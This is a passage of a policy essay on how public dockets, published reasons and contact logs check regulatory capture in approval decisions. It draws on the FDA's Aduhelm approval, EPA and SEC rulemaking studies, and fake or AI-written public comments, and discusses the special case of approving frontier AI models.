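# Public dockets, published reasons and contact disclosure as checks on capture in approval decisions, including approvals of frontier AI models

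## Approval decisions, regulatory capture and the case for a public record

An approval decision is an official decision to let someone release, use or change a particular product, plant or AI model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes such decisions about medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes them about reactors. In 2026, US officials reviewed advanced AI models under a framework that the government has not published. The applicant usually knows the product better than the agency does, and has more money at stake and more contact with the officials than anyone who might object. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator acts for the industry it oversees, against the public interest, because of that industry's influence. Governments try to prevent capture partly by making agencies open their files, list their meetings and explain their decisions.

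### Aduhelm, from halted trials to approval

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody against the amyloid plaques that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in June 2021. Congressional staff then spent 18 months investigating how its maker, Biogen, had won approval, and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees published the findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

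In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two large trials because an independent monitoring committee had concluded that they would probably fail. Fuller data later showed slower cognitive decline in one trial but not in the other, which had an identical design. That May, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, at a conference in Philadelphia, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. The FDA told the congressional staff that such conversations are commonplace. At the formal meeting in June, Biogen and the agency agreed to analyse the data in a joint "working group".

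Biogen's best opportunity to influence the decision came a year before it applied for approval. Between July 2019 and July 2020, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. FDA statisticians were initially part of the working group and raised concerns about the analyses. From about October 2019, they were no longer invited to its meetings.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and in November the FDA took it to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice the agency usually follows but doesn't have to. The agency and the company normally write separate briefings for the panel, but this time they wrote one together, a format the FDA had used only nine times, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the agency's responses to its arguments. In October FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and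 put it in the company's section. The statisticians got a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

Even so, when the panel was asked whether the one positive trial could serve as primary evidence that the drug works, ten of its eleven members voted no and the eleventh was uncertain, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

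On April 7, 2021, an internal council of FDA experts gave an unfavourable opinion on ordinary approval. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering a different standard, "accelerated approval", which requires a company to show only an effect on a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker in this case was the amount of amyloid plaque. Dunn had told the panel in November that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, and the FDA never asked the panel about the change. The FDA approved the drug on June 7 over the dissent of the director of its Office of Biostatistics, and three panel members resigned in protest.

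Aduhelm is atypical. HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals, including ten it picked because interviewees thought them questionable, and 21 raised no concerns of this kind.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of capture that fits approvals best. It requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through an identifiable mechanism. The paper lists 15 mechanisms, including private meetings, jobs for former officials, selective sharing of information, and officials' readiness to believe people from their own social circle. A bad decision that industry did not influence is a policy failure but not capture, and successful lobbying for something that benefits the public is not capture either. The definition includes rules that are too weak and lax enforcement,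 dropping an older assumption, common since the economist George Stigler's work in 1971, that captured regulators mostly shield established firms by over-regulating newcomers.

The Aduhelm case shows how hard the test is to apply. Influence is easy to see in the drafting of the briefing document but harder to see in the drug's label, which at first covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that the FDA itself had suggested the broad wording. Biogen's staff had doubts about it but kept them inside the company.

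The outcome is debatable too. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. But a related drug, lecanemab, which acts on the same marker, passed its own confirmatory trial and won traditional approval in 2023, so the FDA's reliance on plaque as a marker was not foolish. The agency's internal review called the extent of its collaboration with Biogen atypical, but judged their contacts before the application appropriate given how badly patients needed a treatment. The evidence establishes heavy influence over the process but not quite capture.

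In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without this by itself showing capture. People also disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in early 2024 what the regulation of general-purpose AI should aim for, 17 interviews produced 14 distinct goals. Most of those experts did not think that US policy on such systems was captured at the time, though many worried about the level of industry influence.

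Bribery is one of three things that look like capture from outside. In bribery, an official knowingly sells a decision. Capture needs no such deal, and every official involved may be honest, a point *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes. Wei and colleagues leave bribery out of their discussion because it is illegal and, in their view, less relevant to the United States.

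Honest reliance on industry expertise is hard to distinguish from capture because both happen through the same meetings. Regulators need firms' knowledge, and the FDA expects more contact than usual with companies seeking accelerated approval. The 115 contacts in the Aduhelm case are therefore weak evidence of capture. It matters more whether the agency checks what the firm tells it and whether people who disagree reach the same decision-makers. The absence of statisticians in that case is more troubling than the number of meetings.

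Political favouritism, unlike capture, starts with elected politicians or their staff. Coglianese (2009), in *The Transparency President?*, recalls reports from the George W. Bush years that a head of the Environmental Protection Agency changed his mind on an important regulatory decision because of White House pressure. That is capture only if an industry prompted the pressure. The distinction matters in practice because a list of the agency's meetings with companies would not show a call from the president's staff.

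### Rules and approvals

Most of what researchers know about outside influence on US agencies comes from rulemaking rather than approvals. A rule sets a general standard, such as the evidence required for any new Alzheimer's drug, and an approval applies that standard to one product. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1946), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, distinguishes between the two. Under the Act, licensing, which includes granting an approval, produces an "order", defined as the outcome of any matter other than rulemaking.

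Whether a decision counts as a rule or an order determines who gets a say in it. Rules normally go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before it issues the final text. Agencies have no such general duty when they issue orders. The Act sets out a trial-like procedure for some orders, but Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a Congressional Research Service overview, note that the vast majority of agency adjudications (the Act's word for making orders) depart from it. *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), written for ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses the term "informal adjudication" for cases where the law requires no evidentiary hearing. Many approvals have neither a hearing nor a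 comment period, unless a particular statute or the agency adds one.

The role of comments in approvals therefore mostly has to be inferred from studies of other proceedings. Tran and colleagues, for example, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, but all the dockets were for proposed regulations or requests for information, not decisions on one company's product. There are reasons to expect an applicant to have a larger advantage in an approval than firms have in rulemaking. Firms affected by a rule often want different things and will contradict one another in public, whereas an approval has a single applicant, which ran most of the tests. The people who might suffer from a wrong decision may also not know that the agency is making one.

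### Three records and two kinds of transparency

An outsider who wants to check an approval needs to know what material the agency had, who talked to the officials, and why they decided as they did. A separate record covers each of these. The public docket is the open file of the proceeding, with the proposal or application, the evidence, any comments and the final decision. The contact log is a published list of meetings, calls and messages between officials and outside parties about the pending decision. The statement of reasons is the agency's written explanation of what it decided, on what evidence and under what standard.

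Contact logs are a form of what Coglianese calls "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders watch officials act. Statements of reasons are a form of "reasoned" transparency, under which officials must justify the result, apply principles to evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives. A docket serves both. He thinks that reformers overrate fishbowl transparency. Officials who expect strangers to read every exchange may stop voicing dissent or asking questions that might sound dumb, and companies will hold back trade secrets that the regulator needs to see. He also suspects that moving from secrecy to modest openness may change behaviour far more than adding further openness does. Where secrecy is necessary, he argues, requiring officials to give sound reasons can still discipline them.

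The Aduhelm file supports Coglianese up to a point. The FDA published its decision memorandum, so anyone could compare its reliance on plaque with the agency's own guidance of February 2018, which found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit. The FDA answered with newer data from three drug programmes, and outside scientists could judge whether that was good enough. But no statement of reasons would have told them about the paragraph that moved into Biogen's section. Coglianese concedes this limit when he separates a sound justification from a true account of why officials acted. The two-part definition of capture concerns both. Published reasons help outsiders judge whether the outcome was bad, but they need fishbowl transparency to see whether industry influence produced it.

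Disclosure can also work before anyone reads what is disclosed, because officials who expect scrutiny take more care. *Targeted Transparency* (2022) treats government openness laws as a way of regulating the government by giving officials an incentive to reason well. That incentive is only as strong as the chance that disclosure has consequences. For it to have consequences, someone must first record the fact and publish it, then a person able to judge it must read it, and finally a person with power must act on what the reader found.

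The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that the FDA had made no official record of 66 calls and email exchanges with Biogen about Aduhelm. Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency. HHS OIG later found five meetings in the administrative file for a year in which congressional staff had counted at least 40. Across the 24 approvals in its sample, HHS OIG identified 152 meetings, and for 24 percent of them the files mentioned the meeting but contained no minutes or summary. The FDA agreed to HHS OIG's recommendation that it improve its documentation, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as implemented in May 2026.

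The FDA finished its internal review of its dealings with Biogen on May 30, 2021, eight days before the approval. The public first saw the review 19 months later, when the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022) announced the results of the investigation.

The advisory panel and the FDA's statisticians understood the data on Aduhelm well, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, had prompted the internal review by writing to the agency after the panel met. None of them could stop the approval. Another part of the government, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, took the decisive step. In April 2022 it limited coverage of Aduhelm to patients in approved studies, and within a month Biogen told investors that it was largely dismantling the drug's sales operation.

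### What is different about a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A public docket containing everything the agency had seen about such a model would be dangerous in a way that a drug file rarely is. It could include the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and no regulator can recall the copy. The docket could also include hazardous capability findings, which are test results showing that the model can help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Such a finding may be the best reason to refuse or restrict a release, but a detailed description of it may help someone cause that harm.

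The pressure towards capture is also likely to be strong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology moves fast, firms know much more than their regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources, and names AI as a prime example. Those conditions also leave fewer independent readers. In 10 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts brought up "academic capture", in which companies steer research agendas or promote particular researchers, who then advise the government.

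## Public dockets and who files in them

A US agency that makes a rule through notice and comment builds its docket in a fixed order. The *Administrative Procedure Act* requires only the basic steps, and courts have added most of the duties that make the docket useful to outsiders.

### How a docket fills up

Agency staff start work on a rule long before they have to open a docket. They study the problem, ask firms for data and write a draft, and they generally don't have to file records of their calls and meetings during this period. Once the agency publishes the proposal, officials working on the rule are supposed to avoid private contacts about it and to put a record of any that do happen in the public file. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traces this distinction to a 1977 federal appeals court decision.

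According to Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, the proposal must "adequately foreshadow" the final rule and identify the data and analysis on which the agency will rely. Commenters can therefore check the agency's analysis as well as its conclusions.

Anyone may then comment, usually for 60 to 90 days for the air-pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied. The agency must consider and answer every significant comment, as the Supreme Court restated in 2015. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm, notes in its guide to writing adverse comments that the Court suspended an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule in 2024 because it thought the agency had "offered no reasoned response" to a concern that commenters had raised. To trigger the duty to answer, a letter must do more than call a rule bad. For example, it might show with figures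 why a limit is unworkable, and an agency that ignored it would give opponents a ground for challenging the rule.

The agency then publishes the final rule with its answers to the comments. If someone sues, the court judges the rule on the material in the docket, so people who did not file comments mostly lose the chance to raise their objections in court too. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2004 case in which judges refused to hear several of public interest groups' objections to an EPA rule because the groups had not filed written comments, and the state governments' comments they tried to rely on were too vague to have alerted the agency. Access to the courts is also uneven. Pierce notes that a firm can always challenge a rule that costs it money, but courts often turn away individuals who would have benefited from a rule the agency decided not to issue.

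If the final rule departs far from the proposal, a court may decide that the proposal gave inadequate notice and throw the rule out, so the agency does best to settle the main questions before it publishes anything. For its air-pollution rules, the EPA took almost four years on average to reach a proposal and about 18 months more to reach the final rule. By the time most outsiders can read a draft, large changes have become risky for the agency, and the argument is often about details.

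Agencies can also skip notice and comment. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) found that 182 of roughly 600 final rules that six science agencies issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration had bypassed it, though some of those rules may qualify for the Act's exceptions. Many approvals, as noted earlier, have no comment period.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner and colleagues were among the first to measure what happens before an agency proposes a rule. Their study covers 90 rules, nearly all of those the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic emissions from large industrial sources. Each rule applied to one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA was a good agency to study because it had logged many of its early contacts, though the law didn't require it to. It also has a reputation for resisting the cruder forms of capture, such as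 gifts and job offers, so any bias towards industry would more likely come from the procedure than from weak officials.

Law students coded each contact in the docket indexes by date, type and sender. The EPA had an average of 178 contacts per rule with outside parties before publishing a proposal. Industry accounted for nearly all of them, with 84 informal letters, calls and meetings and 86 exchanges that arose from the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts and public interest groups averaged 0.7. The paper puts industry's lead over public interest groups in informal contacts at 170 to one or more, but averages of 84 and 0.7 make it 120 to one. Only about a third of industry's informal contacts were calls or meetings, and most of the rest were letters, though Pierce calls all 178 contacts "meetings" when he retells the study.

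The gap narrowed during the comment period but remained large. Industry filed an average of about 35 comments per rule, or 81 percent of the total, and commented on all 90 rules. Public interest groups filed an average of 2.4 comments per rule, or 4 percent, and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Their comments were twice as likely to arrive late.

The students read the preambles of the final rules, where the EPA lists the significant comments and its answers, and coded each resulting change as weakening or strengthening the rule. The average rule drew 22 significant issues, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Eighty-three percent of these changes weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening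 changes (a correlation of 0.56).

Bargaining continued after the rules were published. At least a fifth of the rules drew petitions or lawsuits, and public interest groups came much closer to parity with industry at this stage. The EPA later revised about 70 percent of the rules, mostly without another round of comments.

Environmental groups had been active in the early years. The EPA was working to a court-ordered deadline for 73 percent of the rules, almost certainly because such groups had sued. These suits cost little and nearly always succeed, because the court only has to decide whether the agency missed a date in the statute. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the suits can backfire, because an agency in a hurry depends even more on the companies that already have the data. Pierce, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work,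 concluded that public interest groups influence rulemaking almost exclusively through the courts.

Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules. Public interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments on each of those 12 and 1.35 on each of the others. Most of the coverage came after the comment period had closed, so the comments may have attracted the reporters rather than the reverse.

### Wealth and expertise in financial rules

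Air toxics may be an extreme case. The rules are highly technical and rarely make the news, and the imbalance is larger than other researchers have found elsewhere. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. According to Wagner and colleagues, business sent over 57 percent of these comments and public interest groups sent 6 percent. Yackee and Yackee found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as its share of the comments rose.

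That influence seems to depend on which other institutions are paying attention. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that attention from Congress constrained the influence of interest groups, but attention from the president did not.

"Business" is a broad category, however, and a small-town bank may want something quite different from a Wall Street one. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a working paper by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), collected all 264,709 comments filed through July 2018, across 239 dockets, on the rules that seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation. The team traced 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, and compared these with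 similar organisations of the same kind that had not commented.

In every category the commenters were richer:

| Type of organisation | Average assets, commented | Average assets, did not comment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits | $98 million | $9 million |
| Credit unions | $675 million | $183 million |
| Industry associations | $9 million | $2 million |

Twelve percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions. Size did not fully explain the difference between types of institution. The model's predicted chance of commenting was 29 percent for a commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets and 12 percent for a non-profit savings association of similar size. Among publicly traded companies, wealth had a modest effect. The predicted chance of commenting rose from about 7 percent for a company worth $1 billion to about 14 percent for one worth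 $1 trillion.

The team then measured success by looking for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. They measured expertise by counting legal citations and terms from a dictionary of finance and banking. Each extra citation was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule, and every ten extra technical terms with about one more. Wealthier companies had more success, and the team attributes much of that link to the expertise in their comments. Campaign donations and declared lobbying spending explained little of it. Non-profits with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer, so wealthy groups were not succeeding simply because they spoke for more people.

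Carpenter and colleagues' measure of success counts matching text in the final rule's preamble, where the agency describes the comments it received, including those it rejected. A match there shows that officials engaged with a comment, but not always that they followed it. When the team read the highest-scoring comments, they found that officials had taken the arguments seriously and often changed the rule. One, from the consumer advocacy group Occupy the SEC, proposed closing a loophole on insider trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed the rule as the group had suggested.

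So wealth is neither necessary nor sufficient. The pattern is also less clear among non-profits than among companies. In an earlier study of thousands of comments on SEC rules, Steven Rashin, who co-wrote the paper, did not find that organisations with more resources won more changes.

### What a count can prove

Capture, as defined earlier, requires both industry influence and a result against the public interest. Companies would fill most of a docket even if the agency were incorruptible, and Pierce explains why with an example. Suppose a clean-air rule would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten firms $1 billion. Each person has $10 at stake and would be foolish to spend more than that studying the rule. Each firm has $100 million at stake and can sensibly spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants. The firms' arguments will fill the docket even though the rule's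 benefits are three times its costs.

Firms also have information the agency needs. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said that without early help from industry, the agency would end up "writing rules that are ridiculous". About half of industry's contacts before the proposals were responses to EPA requests for information. Firms also file more because they may be unable to raise a point in court if they left it out of their comments. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed to aim at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A firm may file such a comment even if it has little hope of persuading the agency.

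Wagner and others told a reporter for Remapping Debate's *Regulators don't listen to us* that it would be rash to conclude from the imbalance that business was in complete control. Public interest groups may be putting less effort into some rules, and an agency may be listening to industry to protect itself from lawsuits. The correlation between industry comments and weakening changes is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because rules with more comments from public interest groups had more weakening changes too. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the two groups' comments rising together. Contentious rules attract more comments from both sides and more changes, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.56 correlation reflects persuasion.

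Some of the changes were probably corrections. Officials who have never run a coke oven will make mistakes in regulating one, and operators will notice them. Wagner and colleagues could not tell large changes from small ones, or find out why the EPA accepted one request and refused another. They assumed that every weakening change came from industry, because the preambles generally don't name the commenters. Their coders also disagreed a good deal. The agreement score for changes that favoured public interest groups was 0.36, well below the 0.75 that Wagner and colleagues regarded as reliable. Better coding would be unlikely to reverse a result as lopsided as 83 percent, but the exact number deserves little weight.

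*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, suggests that the changes agencies make in response to comments can be minor. Agencies changed something in response to 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a substantive change.

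An agency might also propose a tougher rule than it wants so that it has something to concede. Most of the changes would then favour industry, even though the final rule was what officials had intended. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA does this, because courts examine each objection on its merits and give no credit for compromising with industry. They would have needed the agency's earliest drafts to test the idea.

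Evidence from another agency, the SEC, counts against the idea that agencies habitually open with tough proposals. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker report on more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify each question the SEC asked and match it to the answers in the letters, which produced about 395,000 separate positions. Firms agreed with the proposed text 64 percent of the time, and retail investors (ordinary people who buy shares) 39 percent. If the SEC habitually opened with tough proposals, we would expect firms to disagree with its drafts more than other people do.

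After adjusting for the question, the researchers found that firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with a proposal. On provisions that the SEC adopted, the firms' advantage shrank to 1.2 points. Most of their advantage was already there when the comment period opened. Retail investors were about 7 points more likely than average to get the outcome they wanted on provisions that the SEC dropped, but had no such edge on those it adopted. Abandoning a provision is legally easier than rewriting it, so public opposition may get a provision dropped without getting it replaced.

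Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker also compared the letters that the SEC cited in its final rules with the positions it took. The SEC cited academics, auditors and lawyers far more often than their influence on the outcome would predict. A researcher who counted citations would have overestimated that influence, and someone reading the final rule might believe that independent experts had shaped it.

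Each of these designs improves on counting comments, and other studies go further. Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, compared 13,179 draft rules with their final versions and found that agencies more often added language on environmental justice when commenters had raised it. Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used share price movements within a single day to estimate what banks gained by commenting on Federal Reserve rules. An advantage of this measure is that neither the agency nor the commenter sets share prices. But a bank's gain could also be a gain for the public if the comment had removed a pointless cost.

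None of the studies independently measures what the right rule would have been. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker say their findings do not prove capture, since an agency could have good reasons to keep siding with one group. It may be easier to judge whether an approval was right than whether a rule was. A regulator that approves a drug predicts that it will work, and a later trial can show whether the regulator was right. A researcher could test whether approvals that followed heavy contact with the applicant turned out worse than others.

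### Mass, fake and AI-written comments

Advocacy groups have long asked their supporters to send agencies prepared letters. *Public Pressure*, part of Judge-Lord's research on these campaigns, found that they draw attention to a small portion of policies. Most commenters supported the Obama administration's draft policies and opposed the Trump administration's, which reflects the politics of the groups that organised them. Pierce calls virtually all of these letters worthless to officials, who can do little with slogans.

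The evidence mostly supports his view. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found little sign that pressure campaigns directly make a coalition more successful. The effect is hard to isolate, though, because groups may choose to campaign on rules where they expect to win or lose anyway. Coalitions succeeded more often when they got more members of Congress to intervene, but legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business, while public interest coalitions run most of the campaigns.

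In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. The marketing firms that ran it used real people's names without their consent, though the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this. A 19-year-old student used software to file more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

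That docket was useless as a measure of public opinion, and many people's names were attached to views they had never expressed. The legal damage was smaller, because an agency must answer arguments but need not count how many people support each side, and the FCC said it had not relied on comments without substance. If officials had treated the comments as votes, the side with more money or better software would have won.

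Repeated wording used to reveal such campaigns, but language models have removed that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, which is primitive by current standards, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's application to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of the docket. People he asked to distinguish them from comments by humans did no better than chance. He then admitted what he had done and withdrew them. Idaho was seeking an approval, so machine-written comments can be submitted in approval decisions as well as in rulemaking.

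Weiss's comments were short expressions of opinion. Current models can write long comments, each with its own data, citations and objection. An agency may ignore slogans, however many it receives, but it has to answer every significant comment, and challengers may raise any it overlooks in court. One organisation could now generate more plausible objections than an agency has staff to answer.

The same ability could help people who cannot afford a law firm. Carpenter and colleagues trace much of the rich companies' success to legal and technical expertise, which AI has made much cheaper. If their analysis is right, some of the gap should close. But a model can't supply a factory's emission records or a company's unpublished test results, so those who hold such data will keep that advantage.

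Agencies have begun to consider using AI to read public comments. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, reports that Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, has suggested using it to summarise comments on proposed rules. The group has sued that office and three other agencies under FOIA, the US freedom of information law, for their guidance on analysing comments with AI, their instructions to staff, and the systems' inputs and outputs. If software leaves an objection out of its summary, officials may never see it, and outsiders will not be able to tell from the docket, because the comment will still be on file.

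### Remedies

The most direct answer to Pierce's example is to pay for the missing side to take part. California's utilities regulator can order a utility to reimburse a consumer group that has made a "substantial contribution" to one of its decisions. Many of those decisions are about whether to approve a company's request, such as for higher prices or a new power line, when many customers each stand to lose a little. Reimbursing groups afterward gives them a reason to file something useful, but a group without savings has to find the money first.

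The evidence that funding would change outcomes is indirect. Carpenter and colleagues argue that if expertise is what turns wealth into influence, subsidising expertise for poorer groups may reduce the inequality, but they add that their data cannot establish that the link is causal. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, another part of Judge-Lord's research, offers some support from a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Local community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the changes they asked for, but substantive change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns. Good lawyers may have made the difference, though they may also have picked cases they could win.

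Groups can share the cost of expertise without a subsidy. Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that she had found agencies especially responsive to coalitions whose members represented different kinds of constituents. At the SEC, firms that commented through an association were about 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the proposal and 2.5 points more likely to agree with the adopted rule. Those associations are probably better funded, so wealth may again explain some of this.

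Funding and coalitions depend on someone noticing the decision in time, but an appointed advocate would not have to wait for a volunteer. Rossi and Stack (2023) argue that administrative law should treat representation as a basic value, equal to transparency and the giving of reasons. They would have agencies ensure a minimum level of representation and find proxies for absent interests. The Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes briefings by academics, describes a related proposal for a "regulatory public defender", an office that would represent scattered or poorly funded groups.

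The idea suits approvals well because the applicant may otherwise have no opponent. The difficulty is deciding what the absent public wants. For a new Alzheimer's drug, an advocate for patients could reasonably argue for either speed or caution. The advocate would also need a right to attend meetings and put objections in the file. The FDA's own statisticians had objections to Aduhelm, and the agency stopped inviting them to meetings.

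Identity checks would help less than the FCC affair suggests. They would have caught most of the 18 million fakes, but they can't stop real people from signing what a lobbyist's software has written for them. They would also discourage employees who have evidence against their company and need to stay anonymous. In 2021, ACUS recommended a milder measure, which was for agencies to let people report comments filed falsely in their names and ask to have them removed.

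Weighing comments by content makes most fakes harmless, because the thousandth copy of an argument adds nothing to the first. The law already expects roughly this. But it favors whoever can afford the best content, so it works better alongside paid or appointed opponents than alone. The study of 65,000 SEC letters shows that sorting by content is no longer expensive. The EPA's contractors already did it by hand for the air-toxics rules, in reports that often ran to more than 100 pages and set out the agency's answer to each issue. The reports rarely identified who had raised the issue. If the names were added, anyone could check whose objections had changed a rule without hiring law students to code the docket.

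## Meeting logs and lobbying registers

A docket shows who wrote to an agency, but outsiders need a contact log to see who talked to its staff. A log normally gives the date of each conversation, the people present, their employers and the subject, and the better ones also summarise what people said. A lobbying register is a public record in which lobbyists declare their clients, subjects and spending, but it does not have to list individual meetings.

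A log's usefulness depends heavily on when officials have to start keeping it. The EPA's informal contacts before its air-pollution proposals ran 84 to 0.7 in industry's favour, and they took place before officials had any legal duty to record them.

### The courts and off-record contacts

In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed FCC rules on which films and sports events pay-television channels could show. The judges asked the FCC to list its officials' private contacts about the rules, and the list was more than 60 pages long. They objected to having one record for the public and the court and "another for the Commission and those 'in the know'". The ruling, mentioned earlier, told officials to avoid private contacts after a rule was proposed and to file a record of any that happened. Officials generally had to file a record of earlier conversations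 only if the agency based its decision on information from them.

The ban soon weakened. In 1978 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop making agencies follow procedures that Congress had not required. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned EPA limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that coal interests had won a looser limit through a burst of private lobbying after the comment period closed. It objected to nine meetings, including one with President Carter and some with the Senate majority leader, who was from West Virginia, a coal state.

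The same appeals court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the legitimacy of unelected officials depends partly on their openness to the public's ideas and needs, and that the Clean Air Act did not forbid such meetings. The EPA had to put summaries of conversations in the docket if the conversations were centrally relevant to the rule. It could leave out the meeting with the president, as long as it didn't base the rule on facts it had learned there. The judges accepted that presidential pressure might therefore change a rule without appearing in the docket.

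Since then, US officials have been free to talk privately in most rulemakings, and whether they must record the conversation depends on the statute or the agency's own rules. The *Administrative Procedure Act* bans private contacts about the merits of a case only in trial-like proceedings. The *Costle* court thought such contacts more troubling when an agency chooses between rivals for a valuable privilege, because they deny the loser a fair hearing. Many approvals involve neither a trial-like hearing nor a rival applicant, so neither protection applies.

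### Five disclosure systems

| System | Who makes the record | When the duty starts | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC rule on private contacts | The outside party | In most rulemakings, when the FCC releases its proposal | Who attended, with a summary of their data and arguments |
| White House regulatory review log | The review office | When an agency submits a rule for review | Dates, names and subjects of meetings and calls |
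| US financial agencies' logs | Agency staff | July 2010, under voluntary policies | Dates and attendees, with varying detail on content |
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbyists, while the European Commission lists its meetings separately | Before a lobbyist can meet a commissioner or senior official | Lobbyists' clients, budgets and legislative interests |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists | Once a lobbyist's contacts and working time pass set thresholds | Clients, issues, spending, and the agency or house of Congress contacted |

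The FCC's rule is the strictest about content. A company normally has two business days after a meeting to file its summary. The FCC generally bans private contacts about contested applications. The rule is weakest when nobody has opposed an application, because the applicant is then the only party and may talk freely with the FCC.

The White House log covers the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' significant rules for the president. In the 1980s critics complained that businesses were lobbying the office in secret, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered it to keep a public log. OIRA reviews rules rather than approvals of single products, so its log would not normally help someone checking an approval.

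In the EU, commissioners and their closest staff have published their meetings with lobbyists since late 2014, and the Commission extended the practice to its other managers in 2025. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't require a list of meetings. In the executive branch, it counts contacts with White House staff, senior officials and political appointees as lobbying, but generally not contacts with the career scientists who review a product. Most of Biogen's discussions with the FDA about Aduhelm would not have counted.

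### What researchers have found in the logs

The Dodd-Frank Act left regulators to work out the details of the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used the logs of five agencies to count who met officials about the rule between July 2010, when the Act became law, and October 2011, when the agencies proposed the rule. Financial companies accounted for 351 of the 449 contacts, and their law firms and trade associations for another 67, giving the industry 93.1 percent of the total. Public interest groups, unions and researchers had 19. The other 12 were with the rule's original champions: former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, two senators, and their staffs.

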